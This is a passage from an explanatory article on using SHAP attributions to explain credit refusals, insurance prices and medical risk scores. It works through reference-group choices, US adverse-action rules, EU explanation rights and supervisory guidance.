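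Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that explanations consistently increased confidence. All eight estimates are above 1, but by our calculation only four are statistically distinguishable from 1: the average baseline, the conditional version and the last two in the table. For marginal values, which most SHAP software uses outside the path-dependent tree method, the interval is 0.87 to 1.42. The evidence that explanations raise confidence without improving accuracy is much stronger for some versions than for others.

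The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the true outcome. They may have followed the model, or the same cases may have been hard for both. Participants' confidence in their own decisions does not directly measure how much they relied on the model. A stronger test would measure whether explanations make people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

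The study also casts doubt on using automatic tests to choose explanations for people. The zero baseline scored best on a test that removes features in order of importance, but participants found its explanations the most confusing. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although developers often assume that such explanations are easier to use. Automatic tests can help find faults in an explanation method, but a bank has to measure its analysts' decisions to find out whether the explanations improve them.

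## SHAP in regulated credit, insurance and medicine

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The notice must either give the reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the text of the rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

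Lenders typically keep a list of reason codes, each linked to a short standard phrase such as "late payments". SHAP is one way to choose which codes go into the letter.

### From a score to a letter

Suppose a lender approves applications that score at least 60, and one applicant scores 52. The model is a scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. Fewer late payments and lower debts earn more points. This table compares the applicant's points with the averages for three groups:

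| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Just above the pass mark | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Debt | 10 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Late payments, past year | 7 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Late payments, earlier years | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 52 | 58 | 61 | 70 |

The lender can get from the score to the letter in five steps:

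1. Choose a reference group, here the applicants just above the pass mark, and use it as the background data.
2. Compute the SHAP values. In a scorecard, each one is the applicant's points minus the group's average, which gives −5, −3, −2, −2 and +3. They add up to −9, the gap between 61 and 52.
3. Group related features. The two late-payment features together get −4.
4. Rank the negative attributions. Income comes first with −5, then late payments with −4 and debt with −3. Length of credit history raised the score, so it can't be a reason for refusal.
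5. Translate the largest into reason codes. If this lender gives two reasons, the letter lists "income" and "late payments".

Step 3 affects the result. Without grouping, debt would have outranked each of the late-payment features and taken the second place in the letter.

In a scorecard, adding the attributions of related features gives the same result as treating them as a single feature, but the results can differ when features interact. In the earlier loan example, debt and credit history have SHAP values of −4 and 8, which add up to 4, but as a single feature they would get 2.5. A group also needs a name that describes what the model scored, such as "late payments". The name "financial situation" would not tell an applicant whether income or debt was the problem.

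### How the reference group changes the reasons

Changing the reference group changes the letter, although the model and the applicant stay the same:

| Reference group | Income | Debt | Late payments | Length of history | Two main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −5 | −3 | −1 | +3 | Income, debt |
| Just above the pass mark | −5 | −3 | −4 | +3 | Income, late payments |
| All approved | −6 | −4 | −10 | +2 | Late payments, income |

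All of these are exact SHAP values. Checking whether the stated reasons could account for the refusal doesn't settle which list to use either, because both lists pass. If the applicant's income and debt matched the average for all applicants, the score would rise by 8 points to 60, which is enough for approval. If the applicant's income and late payments matched the averages of the group just above the pass mark, the score would rise by 9 points to 61, which is also enough.

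The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, describes two methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any method that produces substantially similar results to either. Our lender could therefore lawfully give "income" and "debt" or "income" and "late payments" as the reasons for the same refusal.

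The Bureau does not list the full set of approved applicants as a reference group. In this example, using that set gives the same two reasons as using only the applicants just above the pass mark, but the reasons might differ for other people. Switching to the full set lowers everyone's attribution for late payments by 6 points and each of their other attributions by only 1 point, so the lender would cite late payments more often.

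For a scorecard, SHAP with either of the Bureau's reference groups reproduces the Bureau's method. This is the best legal argument for SHAP, but it is weaker for a tree ensemble or neural network. When features interact, no factor has a separate score to compare with an average, so it is unclear what a "substantially similar" result would be. SHAP is a reasonable way to extend the method to such models, but the commentary doesn't mention it.

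The lender also has to keep the background rows fixed. Changing them can change which feature ranks first, so if it drew new rows for each letter, two identical applicants could receive different reasons.

### What US rules require

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because its link to creditworthiness seems unclear.

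These requirements count against conditional SHAP values, which can give a negative attribution to a feature that the model doesn't use. A lender using them could cite a factor that did not affect the score. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives unused features zero attribution, but its comparison group comes from the training data. For a model of loan defaults, those data usually describe people who received loans, so the comparison group may not match either of the two groups in the commentary.

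The notice can contain much less information than the SHAP values. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant whose notice lists "income" isn't told how many points it took off their score or how much more income they would have needed.

The reasons for refusing a loan don't always come from the score. If a lender automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason, whatever the SHAP values are. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them.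 The lender must still give its reasons for refusing the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Circular 2022-03 covered creditors who use complex algorithms, including machine learning, in any aspect of their credit decisions, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* (2025). The Bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample forms for adverse action notices, in the same batch.

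The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The commentary described above was still online in August 2026. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile from the same month still describes the sample forms as illustrative and possibly unsuitable for some lenders. A lender whose model relies on unusual data therefore can't assume the standard checklist contains the right reason. The Bureau's notice, quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", so the Bureau could restore some documents. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation.

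Bank supervisors are separately concerned that a bank could lose money by relying on a faulty model. From 2011, their main guidance on this was a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three US agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it applies to a boosted-tree credit model.

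The agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be a more practical way to check that some models are soundly designed than studying the theory. SHAP could serve as such a measure, but the guidance doesn't require it. The guidance doesn't set enforceable standards either, although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

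The agencies also rescinded older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information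 it sent her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because she could not easily understand them. The explanation must show her which of her data the company used. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

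SHAP values don't provide that last kind of explanation. Suppose our applicant would have received 15 points instead of 7 if they had made no late payments in the past year. The lender could run the model on the changed data and then write, "With no late payments in the past year, your score would have been 60 and we would have approved your application." The SHAP value for that feature is −2 when the reference group is just above the pass mark and 0 when it is all applicants, so the lender couldn't tell from either value that this change alone would have been enough.

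The two legal systems therefore favour different kinds of explanation. A two-item list can satisfy Regulation B without showing what would have changed the outcome. In the EU, even exact attributions might fail if they are listed without an explanation of the procedure that the applicant can understand. The Court doesn't prescribe a technique, and national courts still have to judge each explanation.

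Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected its method. The Court decided that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets. SHAP values may help a company explain a score without publishing its formula, but the authority may need the model itself to check them.

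Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems also have a right to ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case does not depend on them.

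### Supervisors, vendors and surveys

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, discuss SHAP by name. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the researchers' own. They recommend that supervisors ask for explanation techniques when a bank uses a model too complex to interpret directly. But they warn that a single technique may not be enough and list several weaknesses of current ones:

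- Explanations may misrepresent the model.
- Small changes in the data can change them drastically.
- They may not apply to a wider population.
- They can look plausible and still mislead.
- No accepted measure shows whether they are correct.

The last of these is only partly true of SHAP. Once a lender has fixed the model, value function and background data, the correct SHAP values are well defined, and an auditor can measure an estimate's error against them. But there is no such standard for judging the choice of background data, as the three letters for our applicant show.

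Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that telling ordinary customers what would have changed the decision may work better than giving them a technical explanation. They also propose limited exceptions for models that are hard to explain but clearly outperform simpler ones, with extra safeguards such as human oversight and frequent testing. A US lender could not use such an exception to avoid giving reasons, because the Bureau's commentary makes no exception for accurate models. One example they cite is a 2021 US handbook with guidance for banks on deciding whether a model was explainable enough for its use, which the agencies rescinded in April 2026.

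Vendors tend to describe what their software can calculate rather than what a rule requires. *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, an entry on a UK government website, describes an NVIDIA method that combines SHAP with clustering so that users can "understand why a decision was made". According to the entry, this "why" consists of numeric contributions and is not causal. Such software can produce the input for a letter, but the lender still has to choose the reference group, combine related features and check that the wording describes what the model scored.

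SHAP is common in UK finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and three quarters of them used AI. Of those, 81% used some method to explain their models. Feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs overall, was the most popular at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. More than half of the firms used at least three methods. Gradient boosting, which suits TreeSHAP, accounted for 32% of all AI uses, more than any other type of model.

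These figures don't show how many lenders use SHAP to choose reasons for refusals. The survey covered every use of AI, and retail banking accounted for only 11% of uses, half the share of operations and IT. 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because they bought models from other companies. A lender that can't run a purchased model on its own reference group can't recompute the seller's SHAP values. The Bank of England planned a fourth survey for 2026, according to its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

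### Insurance and medicine

Insurers use SHAP for internal models as well as for customers. One major European insurance group has used it to make a credit risk model more transparent. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) suggested in 2025 that insurers could allow a complex AI system only with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. It also suggested that insurers consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

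Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from the IAIS of how an insurer might use SHAP to explain a price. The insurer tells the customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages can hide the most useful information, which is whether each factor raised or lowered the premium. Suppose the average premium is 500 euros and the customer pays 620. Driving history adds 80 euros, vehicle type adds 60, location subtracts 40 and everything else adds 20. Dividing the absolute value of each attribution by the sum of those values, 200 euros, gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the customer would not learn that their location had made the policy cheaper.

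Giving the amounts in euros, along with the average premium, would avoid this problem. Customers could then see that the attributions explain the 120-euro difference from the average and not the whole price. The insurer should also name the comparison group, because a young driver's premium might be far above the average for all customers but normal for drivers of the same age.

In medicine, the person reading the explanation is often a doctor or an engineer who can check it against other evidence. For example, when Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to find the temporary fault in a hospital's electronic records, staff could check the records themselves. A rejected loan applicant usually cannot check an explanation this way.

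The legal position may also be different, because the GDPR provision behind the Dun & Bradstreet judgment covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a doctor weighs a risk score alongside an examination and test results, the decision may fall outside that provision. But the doctor still needs to know which patients the model used for comparison. For the 74-year-old man in the earlier mortality example, the comparison with other older men drew more attention to his physical activity, which he and his doctor may be able to do something about.
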